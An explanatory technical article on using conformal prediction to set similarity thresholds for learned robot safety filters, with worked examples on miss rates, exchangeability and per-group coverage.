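# Conformal calibration of similarity thresholds: setting how closely a learned system may approach a known failure

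## Similarity to a failure and the need for a threshold

Conformal calibration of a similarity threshold is a statistical method for deciding how closely a machine may come to a failure that someone has shown it. It is meant for systems that perceive the world through a learned model, where people can't specify the forbidden situations as coordinates but can point to an example. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a Franka Research 3 arm with a camera uses a brush to sweep chocolates across a table. Its user gives it a photograph in which the chocolates lie in a part of the table where they must not go. The arm then has to avoid situations that look too similar to the photograph, so someone has to set a threshold for similarity. Engineers cannot settle during training what will count as a failure, because a corner that has to stay clear in one job may be the place to collect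 the objects in the next.

### From a photograph to a failure set

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, because a small change in lighting alters most of the pixels even when the chocolates are the same. Systems of this kind first pass each image through an encoder, a neural network that turns an observation into a list of numbers called the latent state. This list can be long. In a closely related robot set-up, the encoder divides each camera image into 256 patches and produces 384 numbers for each, nearly 100,000 in all.

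A world model encodes observations as latent states and predicts the next latent state from an action. The sweeping robot uses *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which keeps an existing image encoder, DINOv2, unchanged and trains a second network on top of it. This network takes the last few latent states and actions and outputs the next latent state. Training minimises the squared difference between that output and the encoder's output for the image that actually came next. A planner can then try an action in the model before the arm moves. Zhou and colleagues used this to reach goals by having the user supply an image of the desired outcome and the planner search for actions whose predicted latent state is as close as possible to that of the goal. A photograph of misplaced chocolates instead marks an outcome to avoid.

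The encoder turns this photograph, too, into a latent state, the failure representation. Call it c, and call the present or predicted latent state z. A common way to compare them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(z, c) = (z · c) / (‖z‖ ‖c‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Suppose latent states had only two coordinates and c = (4, 3), which has length 5. For z = (3, 4) the similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. For z = (4, −3) it is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, and for z = (−3, 4) it is 0. The similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so (6, 8) also gives 0.96.

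We define the score s as minus the similarity, so that it is low near failure. A distance between latent states would serve equally well. The user picks a threshold δ, and the system treats every state with s at or below δ as part of the failure set. With δ = −0.8, the failure set in the two-dimensional example contains every latent state whose direction lies within about 37 degrees of (4, 3).

A safety filter uses the failure set to decide when to intervene. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as a component between the decision-making software and the machine that monitors proposed commands and changes them only when safety requires it. The proposals may come from a planner, a trained policy or a person with a joystick. In the simplest designs, the filter either lets the proposed action through or substitutes a fallback action. It has to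 check further ahead than the next instant, because failure can become unavoidable before it occurs. The unsafe set consists of the failures themselves and the states from which no action can prevent failure.

### Filters built for one failure

The older design has no failure photograph in it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They collected 1,300 recordings of the arm: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the bag being lifted cleanly and 150 of candy landing on the table. They labelled the visible spills by hand and trained a small network, the classifier, to output a number ℓ(z) for each latent state, positive for safe and negative for failure. The training loss is

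average over safe images of max(0, m − ℓ(z)) + average over failure images of max(0, m + ℓ(z)),

where m is a small positive constant. A safe image adds nothing to the loss once its output exceeds m, and a failure image adds nothing once its output falls below −m. The failure set is then every latent state with a negative output.

From this classifier they computed a safety value function, which gives the lowest classifier output the system will reach from a state if it does its best to avoid failure. In one recording of a simulated task where the arm must not topple two red blocks, the classifier marked only the last frame, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the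 bag by the wrong end. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%.

All of this work covers only one failure. If the user wants to prevent a different one, such as the bag touching a glass, somebody has to label new images, train a new classifier and recompute the value function. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, point out that the number of specialised filters grows with the number of requirements. They propose a single filter that takes the requirement as a sentence, rather than as an image as the sweeping robot does.

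The classifier's output is a poor measure of closeness to a failure. The loss above is flat beyond m, so training does not push the classifier to give a near miss a lower value than a state far from any spill. The output also refers only to spills, whatever photograph the user supplies. Similarity to c varies continuously by construction, and the user can change the failure by replacing c. Agrawal and colleagues showed their robot a forbidden region lying between two for which they had trained fixed filters. The similarity-based filter detected it, and none of the fixed filters did. They assume, however, that the failure image resembles something in the world model's training data. They also had to train an additional small network to make similarity track the positions of the objects.

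*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sorts current filter designs by where the safety labels enter: in a network on top of an unchanged world model, in the training of the world model itself, or in a separate encoder beside it. In each case the filter compares a number with a cut-off.

### Why 0.8 is not a safety margin

Choosing that cut-off by eye can be arbitrary. For example, someone might treat everything above a similarity of 0.8 as a failure just because 0.8 sounds high.

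A similarity score depends on the encoder as much as on the pictures. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two image encoders with the same architecture, trained on the same 10 million images. One, a CLIP encoder, also learned from the captions, while the other, a DINO encoder, learned from the images alone. They were about equally good as a basis for recognising everyday objects (65.8% and 66.4% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test). Yet some pairs of images had a similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other, with either encoder giving the higher score. These pairs were found by searching for them, so they don't show how common such disagreements are. A second test, which involved no such search, used images that each showed a different letter or digit. The average similarity over all pairs was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so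 with a threshold of 0.8, the average pair would count as alike for DINO and different for CLIP.

Similarity scores from DINOv2, the sweeping robot's encoder, can differ from CLIP's in the same way. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for image pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, to find visible differences that barely change CLIP's embeddings.

The same cosine similarity can correspond to very different levels of human-rated similarity in different text encoders. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six widely used sentence encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with the strictest encoder and 84.5% with the most lenient,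 while people rated 24.5% of them at 0.8 or more. Each encoder places its vectors within its own narrow range of directions, so even unrelated sentences can score high. The six still agreed with people about equally well on which pairs were more similar than others. The order of the scores is therefore informative, but their absolute values mean very little until someone checks them against labelled examples.

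There is also a mathematical reason to distrust cosine similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommendation models, which predict how well an item suits a user from the dot product z · c of their vectors. If the first coordinate of every item is multiplied by 3 and the first coordinate of every user is divided by 3, the predictions stay the same but the cosines between items change. For example, the items (4, 3) and (4, −3), with a similarity of 0.28, become (12, 3) and (12, −3), with a similarity of 0.88. Steck and colleagues proved that one common way of training these models does not determine such scale factors. Another way does, but whether the resulting similarities are good is an open question. The proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse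 one, which seems right to the extent that training those networks does not involve cosines.

Tacheny then translates the cosine onto a scale of human similarity judgments, which makes encoders comparable but does not give a safety margin either. A translated value of 0.8 estimates how similar people would judge the pair to be, not how many failures fall below 0.8.

Cut-offs chosen by hand are normal in robotics, but they do not come with an error rate. Nakamura and colleagues set their filter to intervene when the value function fell to 0.4 in the block simulation and to 0.3 on the real arm. The theoretical cut-off is 0, and they note that practitioners add some slack for numerical errors and delays. This is sensible engineering, but nobody could work out from a cut-off of 0.3 how many spills to expect.

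### Missed failures and false alarms

A threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A missed failure is a true failure that the system does not recognise because its score lies above δ. A false alarm is a safe state or action that the system treats as unsafe.

Suppose a user has labelled eleven images, five as failures and six as safe, and the system has scored each against a failure representation (the numbers are invented):

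- Failures: −0.95, −0.91, −0.86, −0.78, −0.66
- Safe: −0.83, −0.74, −0.72, −0.61, −0.42, −0.20

| Threshold δ | Missed failures (of 5) | False alarms (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.60 | 0 | 4 |

Raising δ towards zero enlarges the failure set, which catches more failures but also blocks more safe states. No threshold classifies every image correctly here, because one safe image (−0.83) scores closer to failure than two of the failures do. Only a better score could fix that. Either missed failures or blocked safe states can easily be eliminated alone. For example, at δ = 1 the system misses no failures because it treats every state as one, so the arm never sweeps anything.

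A stricter threshold can prevent only a few more failures while leaving many more tasks unfinished. In the block simulation, Nakamura and colleagues also tested a competing filter, which blocks an action when its estimated risk exceeds a limit set by hand. With the limit at 0.1, the robot toppled a block in 28% of 50 trials and left the task unfinished in 4%. When they halved the limit to 0.05, toppling fell only to 22%, while unfinished tasks rose to 70%.

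A single accuracy figure can hide which kinds of error a system makes. For a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle, the same authors compared a monitor that received the car's exact position with one that used camera images and the car's heading. Their F1 scores, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, were 0.987 and 0.984. The published shares imply that the position-based monitor passed about 5% of unsafe states as safe and the camera-based monitor about 1.4%, while the camera-based monitor raised more than twice as many false alarms. For someone worried about collisions, the camera-based monitor is clearly better, despite its slightly lower F1 score.

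In most safety applications, limiting misses comes first, even if that means more false alarms. Counting misses on a short list of failures is not enough to establish the miss rate. In the example, δ = −0.66 catches all five failures, but a sixth may resemble the photograph less than any of them. Even a threshold fixed beforehand that misses one failure in five will catch all of five independent failures about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and catching all five is still weaker evidence if the threshold was chosen after looking at them. The problem is to use a set of labelled failures to choose δ so that the user knows, before the robot moves, that the miss rate will be no higher than an acceptable level α, such as 10%.

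## Computing the threshold from labelled failures

Conformal prediction solves this problem using only the order of the scores. The user scores N labelled failures, sorts the scores and takes one of them as the threshold δ. Its rank depends only on N and α. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains the general method, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability. A safety filter only checks whether the set for a state includes "failure", and treats the state as a failure if it does.

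### Exchangeability

The method assumes that the N calibration failures and the new failure are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Given the N + 1 values, every order is then equally likely. If one failure scores −0.9 and another −0.6, each is equally likely to be the new one.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but some dependent draws are too. Suppose a folder holds photographs of three spills and two toppled blocks, and someone draws two at random without putting the first back. The first is a spill with probability 3/5. If it was, the second is a spill with probability 2/4, so the draws are dependent. Yet a spill followed by a toppled block has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and the reverse order has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10. The order doesn't change the probability, so the draws are exchangeable.

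Dependence can also be positive. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. For example, someone might pick one of two lamps at random and take all N + 1 photographs under it. One dark photograph then makes it more likely that the others are dark, but the order of the photographs still carries no information.

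If a team randomly shuffles a fixed pool of recorded failures and sets some aside for calibration, the draws are exchangeable, however the pool was collected. The guarantee then covers another failure drawn from the same pool. Shuffling does not show whether future failures will behave like further draws from that pool.

If twenty frames come from one video of a spill and the next frame comes from another video, the frames are not exchangeable, because the first twenty resemble each other more than they resemble the last. The usual remedy is to take one score from each incident. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that may spill things. It takes the short sequence of actions that led to the spill in each unsafe recording, and computes the score as 1 minus the highest failure probability that the learned model predicted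 during that sequence.

### The rank argument

Suppose first that no two of the N + 1 scores are equal. There are (N + 1)! possible orders, all equally likely. The new failure has any given rank in N! of these orders, so it has that rank with probability N!/(N + 1)! = 1/(N + 1).

Now let δ be the k-th smallest of the N calibration scores. The new score is at most δ exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, which means that it takes one of the first k positions among all N + 1. Therefore

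P(new score ≤ δ) = k/(N + 1).

This probability is the coverage, since the system treats states with scores at or below δ as failures. The user wants it to be at least 1 − α, and wants the smallest k that achieves this, because a larger k means more false alarms. The answer is

k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Scores can tie, for instance because the software rounds them. If we break ties at random, the new failure is still equally likely to take any position, and its score is at most δ whenever it is among the first k. The system also recognises the new failure if it lands in a later position with a score equal to δ, so the coverage with ties is at least k/(N + 1).

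If there are no ties, the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(N + 1), because rounding up adds less than 1 to k. It can therefore exceed the target by less than 5 percentage points with 19 failures, and by less than 1 with 99. With ties, the coverage can exceed this bound. For example, if an encoder gave every image the same score, δ would equal that score, every state would count as a failure, and the coverage would be 100%.

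The "+ 1" in the formula is easy to leave out. With 20 failures and a 90% target, the formula sets δ to the 19th smallest score, which gives a coverage of 19/21, or about 90.5%. Without the "+ 1", δ would be the 18th smallest score. 90% of the calibration failures would lie at or below it, but the actual coverage would be 18/21, or about 86%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the correction is equivalent to lowering the allowed share of misses on the calibration set from α to α − (1 − α)/N. With 20 failures and α = 0.1, this share is 5.5%, so at most one miss is acceptable. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected version and describes its error level as approximate for that reason. The difference hardly matters with a thousand failures, but people rarely have that many.

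### An example with nineteen failures

Suppose a user has 19 photographs of failures, none of them used in training, and the system has computed the similarity of each to the failure representation. These invented similarities run from highest to lowest, so the corresponding scores run from lowest to highest:

0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74, 0.71, 0.68, 0.63, 0.52

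| Allowed miss rate α | (1 − α)(N + 1) | k | Threshold δ | Cut-off as a similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 16 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 18 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 19 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 20 | none | none |

For a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the second-lowest similarity, 0.63, and for 5% it is the lowest, 0.52. A cut-off of 0.8 would have missed seven of these nineteen failures.

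It can be simpler to count up from the lowest score. Mootz and colleagues use a score that is high for unsafe actions and take the ⌊α(N + 1)⌋-th lowest score among the N unsafe examples as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 19 failures and α = 0.1, this is again the second-lowest score.

For a miss rate of 1% the formula asks for the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist. By convention δ is then infinite, and the system treats every state as a failure. A finite threshold requires k ≤ N, which means α(N + 1) ≥ 1, or

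N ≥ 1/α − 1.

A user therefore needs at least 9 failures for a miss rate of 10%, 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. This requirement follows from the rank argument and does not depend on the quality of the encoder. With 19 known failures, a new failure has a 1/20 probability of scoring lower in similarity than all of them, and any finite threshold taken from their scores would then miss it.

A threshold computed from only the minimum number of failures is also fragile. At α = 0.05, the threshold here depends entirely on the photograph with a similarity of 0.52. If someone had labelled it a failure by mistake, the robot would be much more cautious than necessary. With 39 failures and the same α, the threshold would be the second-lowest similarity, and a single wrong label would have less effect.

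The calculation can also run in reverse, starting from a new state and asking at which α it would count as a failure. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration failures with a score at least as high as the new one) / (N + 1),

and the state counts as a failure when p > α. For a new state with a similarity of 0.70, three calibration failures are no more similar than that (0.68, 0.63 and 0.52), so p = 4/20 = 0.2. The state is a failure at α = 0.1. With a similarity of 0.55, p = 2/20 = 0.1, and the state is a failure at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.1. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes to show this number to a test pilot, who can watch it during the flight and abort when it exceeds the chosen miss rate. A pilot should not read it as the probability that the aircraft is in danger. It only compares the present situation with past failures, and ignores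 how many harmless situations look the same.

### Why calibration uses only failures

In the example, every calibration photograph showed a failure. Adding photographs of safe states would have changed what the guarantee covers. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled images, 20 of them failures, and calibrates its system so that at most 5% of all its decisions are wrong. A system that misses all 20 failures but raises no false alarms would pass, because it is wrong in only 2% of cases. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a predictor that is wrong for 5% of people overall, but for 10% of men and no women, and notes that both groups could object to the 5% figure.

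The solution is to run the calculation separately within each class. This is legitimate because the failures in an exchangeable data set are themselves exchangeable: swapping two failures leaves the joint distribution as it was and does not change which positions in the list hold failures. The rank argument then applies with N as the number of failures alone, and gives

P(new score ≤ δ | the new state is a failure) ≥ 1 − α.

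This is class-conditional calibration. Vovk notes that it lets the user set separate error levels for the counterparts of the false positive and false negative rates. His example is a spam filter, where discarding a real email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

The threshold δ is set without safe examples, so it does not depend on how common failures are in the data. A team can provoke failures until they make up half of its recordings and still use the threshold on a robot that rarely fails, as long as the provoked failures are of the kind that will occur in use.

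Much of the work on robot monitoring calibrates on normal or successful runs rather than failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds for a two-armed robot from recordings of normal operation only. It uses a score that is high for unusual behaviour, smooths the score over each recording, and takes the maximum. It flags a new recording if this maximum exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of the maxima from normal operation, which limits the false alarm rate to about α. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) likewise calibrates on successful runs, and bounds the probability of flagging a successful run as a failure.

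This approach needs no data from deliberately caused failures, and a detector trained only on normal behaviour may detect failures that no one thought of. However, it gives no bound on misses. If the score were a random number unrelated to what the camera sees, a threshold that flags 5% of normal runs would also flag only 5% of failures, and the guarantee on false alarms would still hold. For a robot that must not hurt anyone, I think the false-alarm rate is the wrong quantity to guarantee, at least if labelled failures are available.

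### From Vovk's group to robot warning systems

Angelopoulos and colleagues trace conformal prediction to papers by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and others in 1998 and 1999, and further back to the statistician Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance regions in the 1940s. The original version was slow because it retrained the model for every possible label of a new example. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues replaced it with a version that trains the model once and calibrates on separate data. The threshold rule above is of this second type, now usually called split conformal prediction. Vovk and others extended the method to separate categories in 2003.

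Roboticists adopted the method later, at first mostly to limit false alarms. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, review applications to anomaly detection and mention several that calibrate the false alarm rate but only one that calibrates the miss rate on unsafe examples. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated the miss rate for warning systems. They asked whether 30 examples of dangerous situations could guarantee a miss rate of 5%.

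In their set-up, a model predicts what will happen next, and a score measures how safe the predicted future looks. The true outcome later shows whether the situation was unsafe. The algorithm keeps the scores of the unsafe cases, discards the rest, and raises an alarm when a new score ranks low enough among them. Their rule gives the same cut-off as the formula above, except when (1 − α)(N + 1) is a whole number, when it uses the next rank. With 19 failures and α = 0.05, it would therefore always raise an alarm. They recommend about 1.5/α − 1 unsafe examples, or roughly 30 for a miss rate of 5%.

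Conformal prediction can work with so few failures because its 5% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new failures, as Luo and colleagues explain. A particular threshold may do worse, and even a perfect result on a short list of failures is weak evidence that its miss rate is low. Luo and colleagues compare this with a standard bound from statistical learning, which would require about 600 failures to certify a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence, even if the threshold missed none of them. That comparison overstates the difference in how many failures are needed. For a threshold fixed beforehand that misses none, an exact calculation requires only 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Conformal prediction still needs fewer, and it also sets the threshold.

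They first tested the method on a warning system for drivers. An existing model, Trajectron++, predicted the paths of other road users. The score was the predicted distance to them, adjusted so that those in the direction of travel counted as closer. The nuScenes data set had 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and a data set from Lyft had about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Paths within a scene depend on each other, so the researchers drew one at random from each scene. They calibrated on 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound and within one or two percentage points of the chosen level. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

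The second test used a simulated gripper that picks up objects. The score was a neural network's estimate of the probability that a grasp would succeed, and the system had to warn of failed grasps. With α = 0.05, it missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With α = 0.1, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. The miss rates were as intended in both tests, but the false alarm rates depended on how well the score separated failures from successes. The conditions also favoured the method, because randomly splitting one data set makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable.

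Luo and colleagues also proved that no warning system that relies only on the order of the scores can both guarantee a miss rate of α from N failures and have a false alarm rate below 1 − (N + 1)α. With only the 19 failures of the earlier example and α = 0.01, this limit is 80%. A system could come close to it by raising an alarm at random 80% of the time and otherwise using the cut-off of 0.52. It would miss 0.2 × 1/20 = 1% of failures, as required, but would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

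Recent systems apply the same idea to other kinds of alarm. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), for instance, uses it to control the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm. The paper also describes the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, a related statistical method that picks a threshold from the sorted scores of one class. This threshold keeps the error on that class below the chosen level with high probability, rather than on average.

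### Why the bound holds for a poor score

The rank argument holds even if the score is poor, because it requires only that the N + 1 scores be exchangeable. Applying the same fixed function to exchangeable images always produces exchangeable scores. Shafer and Vovk stress that the confidence level is valid for any distribution of the data and any measure of unusualness the user picks.

Luo and colleagues tested this on the gripper by mixing more and more random noise into the score until only noise was left. The miss rate stayed within the bound throughout, but with pure noise the false alarm rate was between 90% and 95%. This is expected because such a score has the same distribution for safe states and failures, so a threshold that flags 95% of failures also flags about 95% of safe states.

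The developers must fix the score, including the encoder, any network on top of it and the failure representation, before they see the calibration failures. If they train the encoder on the calibration images, it may learn to place those images close to the failure representation. A new failure that wasn't used in training will then tend to score higher than the calibration failures, so its rank is no longer equally likely to take every value. For the same reason, the developers must keep the photograph that serves as the failure representation out of the calibration set, since its similarity to itself is always 1.

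Choosing between finished scores can also break the guarantee, even without training. Suppose a team has nine failures and α = 0.1, so that δ is the highest of nine scores, and each score is a random number between 0 and 1. A new failure exceeds δ with probability 1/10, as intended. If the team instead computes two such random scores for each image and keeps whichever gives the lower threshold, because it seems to cause fewer false alarms, the coverage falls to 9/10 × 18/19, or about 85%, so the miss rate is nearly 15%. If the team picks the best of ten, the miss rate is about 27%. Each threshold is valid by itself, but the team has selected the one for which the calibration failures happened to have low scores.

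In practice, different encoders' scores for the same images are usually correlated, so comparing a few encoders would normally do less damage. The safe procedure is to compare them on one set of failures and compute δ on another, although this splits a list that is often already short.

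## What the stated probability covers

A user who has calibrated a threshold correctly with α = 0.1 can say that the system recognises a new failure with a probability of at least 90%. The rank argument supports this figure only as an average over the calibration sets the user might have collected and over all kinds of failure. The figure does not indicate how often failures occur, and it ignores their severity, so a broken glass counts the same as a misplaced chocolate.

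### Luck in the calibration set

Any one calibration set fixes the share of future failures that δ will catch, and this share can lie above or below 90%.

In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the exact distribution of this share for failures that are independent draws from one distribution, with continuous scores. A score's percentile is the proportion of all possible failures that score no higher. The percentiles of independent draws are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the encoder. The coverage of δ is the percentile of the k-th smallest score, so it is distributed like the k-th smallest of N independent uniform random numbers, which has the Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(N + 1), which agrees with the rank argument. If scores can tie, the coverage is at least as good as in the continuous case.

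The k-th smallest number lies below some value t exactly when at least k of the N numbers do. Therefore

P(coverage < t) = P(at least k successes in N trials with success probability t).

With 19 failures and α = 0.1, k is 18, and the probability that coverage falls below 80% is 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.083. Even with no mistakes, about one user in twelve would get a threshold that misses more than a fifth of all failures. The textbook also gives a simpler bound, exp(−2NΔ²), on the chance that coverage falls short of the target by Δ or more, but it is loose for short lists. Here it gives 68%, compared with the 8% calculated above.

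| Calibration failures N | Rank k for 90% on average | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that it is below 80% | Rank for 90% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 42% | 8.3% | none |
| 50 | 46 | 43% | 1.9% | 49 |
| 100 | 91 | 45% | 0.2% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 48% | below 0.1% | 916 |

With the usual rank, the coverage is below 90% for almost half of all calibration sets. Collecting more failures brings the coverage closer to 90% but doesn't change how often it falls below. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which is far more failures than most robotics teams will ever record. With that many, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

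The last column of the table shows a stricter alternative. The user asks for a coverage of at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − γ, where γ is the acceptable chance of an unlucky calibration set. The right rank is the smallest k for which

P(at least k successes in N trials with success probability 1 − α) ≤ γ.

For N = 100, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this probability is 5.8% for k = 95 and 2.4% for k = 96, so δ is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. The average coverage rises to 96/101, or about 95%, and so does the number of false alarms. This version also needs more failures before any finite threshold exists, because even the highest score meets the requirement only if (1 − α)^N ≤ γ. With 95% confidence, the minimum is 29 failures for a miss rate of 10% (the average-coverage version needs 9), 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

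The appropriate version depends on how often someone calibrates. A company that calibrates each of a thousand robots on its own recorded failures can use the average version, since good and bad thresholds will roughly balance across the fleet. For a single threshold that will stay in use for years, the high-confidence version is usually better, because an unlucky calibration set would affect every future run.

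The high-confidence version requires failures to be independent, while the average guarantee requires only that they be exchangeable. Suppose a team has only 20 recordings of failures, shuffles them, and calibrates on the first 19. The recordings are exchangeable after the shuffle, but choosing the 19 determines which one remains, so coverage for that calibration set is either 0% or 100%. Averaged over shuffles, coverage is still at least 90%.

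The Beta law also fails for the original form of conformal prediction, which reuses the training data for calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score that gives zero coverage for roughly a share α of all calibration sets, though ordinary scores can behave much better. Feldman and colleagues, whose robot warning system uses a variant of the original form, repeated their calibration 1,000 times, each time with 30 simulated failures. Coverage varied between repetitions but mostly stayed near the target, and it varied less with 60 or 120 failures.

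### Different kinds of failure

Coverage is the share of all failures that a system catches, so a system can have 90% coverage and still miss one kind of failure entirely. If half of all failures are spills and half are toppled blocks, a system that catches every spill and 80% of the toppled blocks has 90% coverage. If 90% of failures are spills and the rest are toppled blocks, a system that catches every spill and no toppled blocks also has 90% coverage. A high-confidence threshold does not rule out the second case, since it only makes the share of all failures caught more certain.

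A team can check for such gaps by computing coverage separately for each kind of failure on a test set and looking at the lowest value, a measure that *A Gentle Introduction* recommends. To guarantee a miss rate for each kind, the team has to apply the quantile rule to each separately, just as class-conditional calibration applies it to failures alone. The team must define the kinds of failure without looking at the calibration scores.

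The nineteen photographs in the earlier example had a common similarity cut-off of 0.63 at α = 0.1. Suppose ten of them show spills, with a lowest similarity of 0.52, and nine show toppled blocks, with a lowest similarity of 0.74. If each group has its own cut-off, the rule gives k = ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10 for the spills and k = ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9 for the blocks, so the cut-off is the lowest similarity in each group. This makes the filter more cautious about spills and less cautious about blocks.

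This works directly when the system can observe the group, for example when the groups are lighting conditions or parts of the table. Grouping by kind of failure is harder because the filter cannot classify a new state as a spill, a toppled block or neither. It therefore has to treat the state as a failure if any group's threshold would. If all groups share one score, this means applying the most cautious threshold, 0.52, to every state. Separate failure representations for spills and blocks would at least partly avoid this, since each would have its own score.

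The number of recorded failures required grows with the number of groups, because each group needs at least 1/α − 1. With α = 0.05 and eight kinds of failure, that is 152 recordings instead of 19. If the system cannot observe the group, a single rare kind of failure with too few recordings for a finite threshold would make it treat every state as a failure. The team can merge rare kinds with others or accept a higher miss rate for them. For example, five recordings are enough for a miss rate of 1/6.

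Setting a lower overall miss rate can also protect groups that nobody has defined. If a group makes up at least a share w of all failures, and the overall miss rate is at most αw, then the miss rate within the group is at most αw/w = α. To limit misses to 10% in every group that accounts for at least a fifth of failures, the user can calibrate on all failures with a miss rate of 2%, which requires at least 49 failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial, since it only makes the system more cautious everywhere.

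Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual situation, such as a particular spill seen under a particular light from a particular angle. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if situations vary continuously and none recurs exactly, no method can usefully provide one without assumptions about the distribution. At α = 0.1, any rule with such a guarantee must treat every state, however harmless, as a failure with a probability of at least 90%, so it does no better than an alarm that goes off at random 90% of the time.

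The proof compares the real world with an imagined one that differs only in that some state x is a failure and turns up once in a billion runs. The guarantee must hold in the imagined world too, so the rule must flag x there for at least 90% of calibration sets. Almost none of those sets contain x, so they look the same as calibration sets from the real world, and the rule must flag x about as often in the real world. Since x could be any state, the rule must flag every state about that often. For methods that predict a number, the same reasoning gives an interval of infinite length at least 90% of the time.

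This result does not apply to calibration by group, because each group appears many times in the data. A team could also avoid it by assuming something about how failures vary between similar situations, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

### How often failures go unnoticed

The miss rate is a proportion of failures, and most people who ask about safety want a proportion of runs. Let β be the probability that a run ends in failure when no filter intervenes. Then

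P(failure without a warning) = P(no warning | failure) × P(failure) ≤ αβ.

If a robot fails in 1% of runs and α is 0.1, at most 0.1% of runs end in a failure without a warning. Feldman and colleagues state this bound for whole runs. In their set-up, a person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it first becomes unsafe. They calibrate on the N states where this happened. The system checks every state during a new run. A run without a warning has no warning at its last state either, so the miss rate for runs cannot exceed the miss rate for those final states. The bound therefore counts a warning at the last moment as a success. The person labelling the runs can allow for this by stopping them early, when a collision looks imminent.

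They tested the bound on a simulated quadcopter that flew towards a goal among obstacles its controller did not know about. It crashed in 52% of runs, so with α = 0.2 the bound on crashes without a warning is 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10%. They calibrated the warning threshold 20 times, using 25 crashes each time, and evaluated it on 500 further runs. The share of runs that crashed without a warning stayed within the bound for every α they tried.

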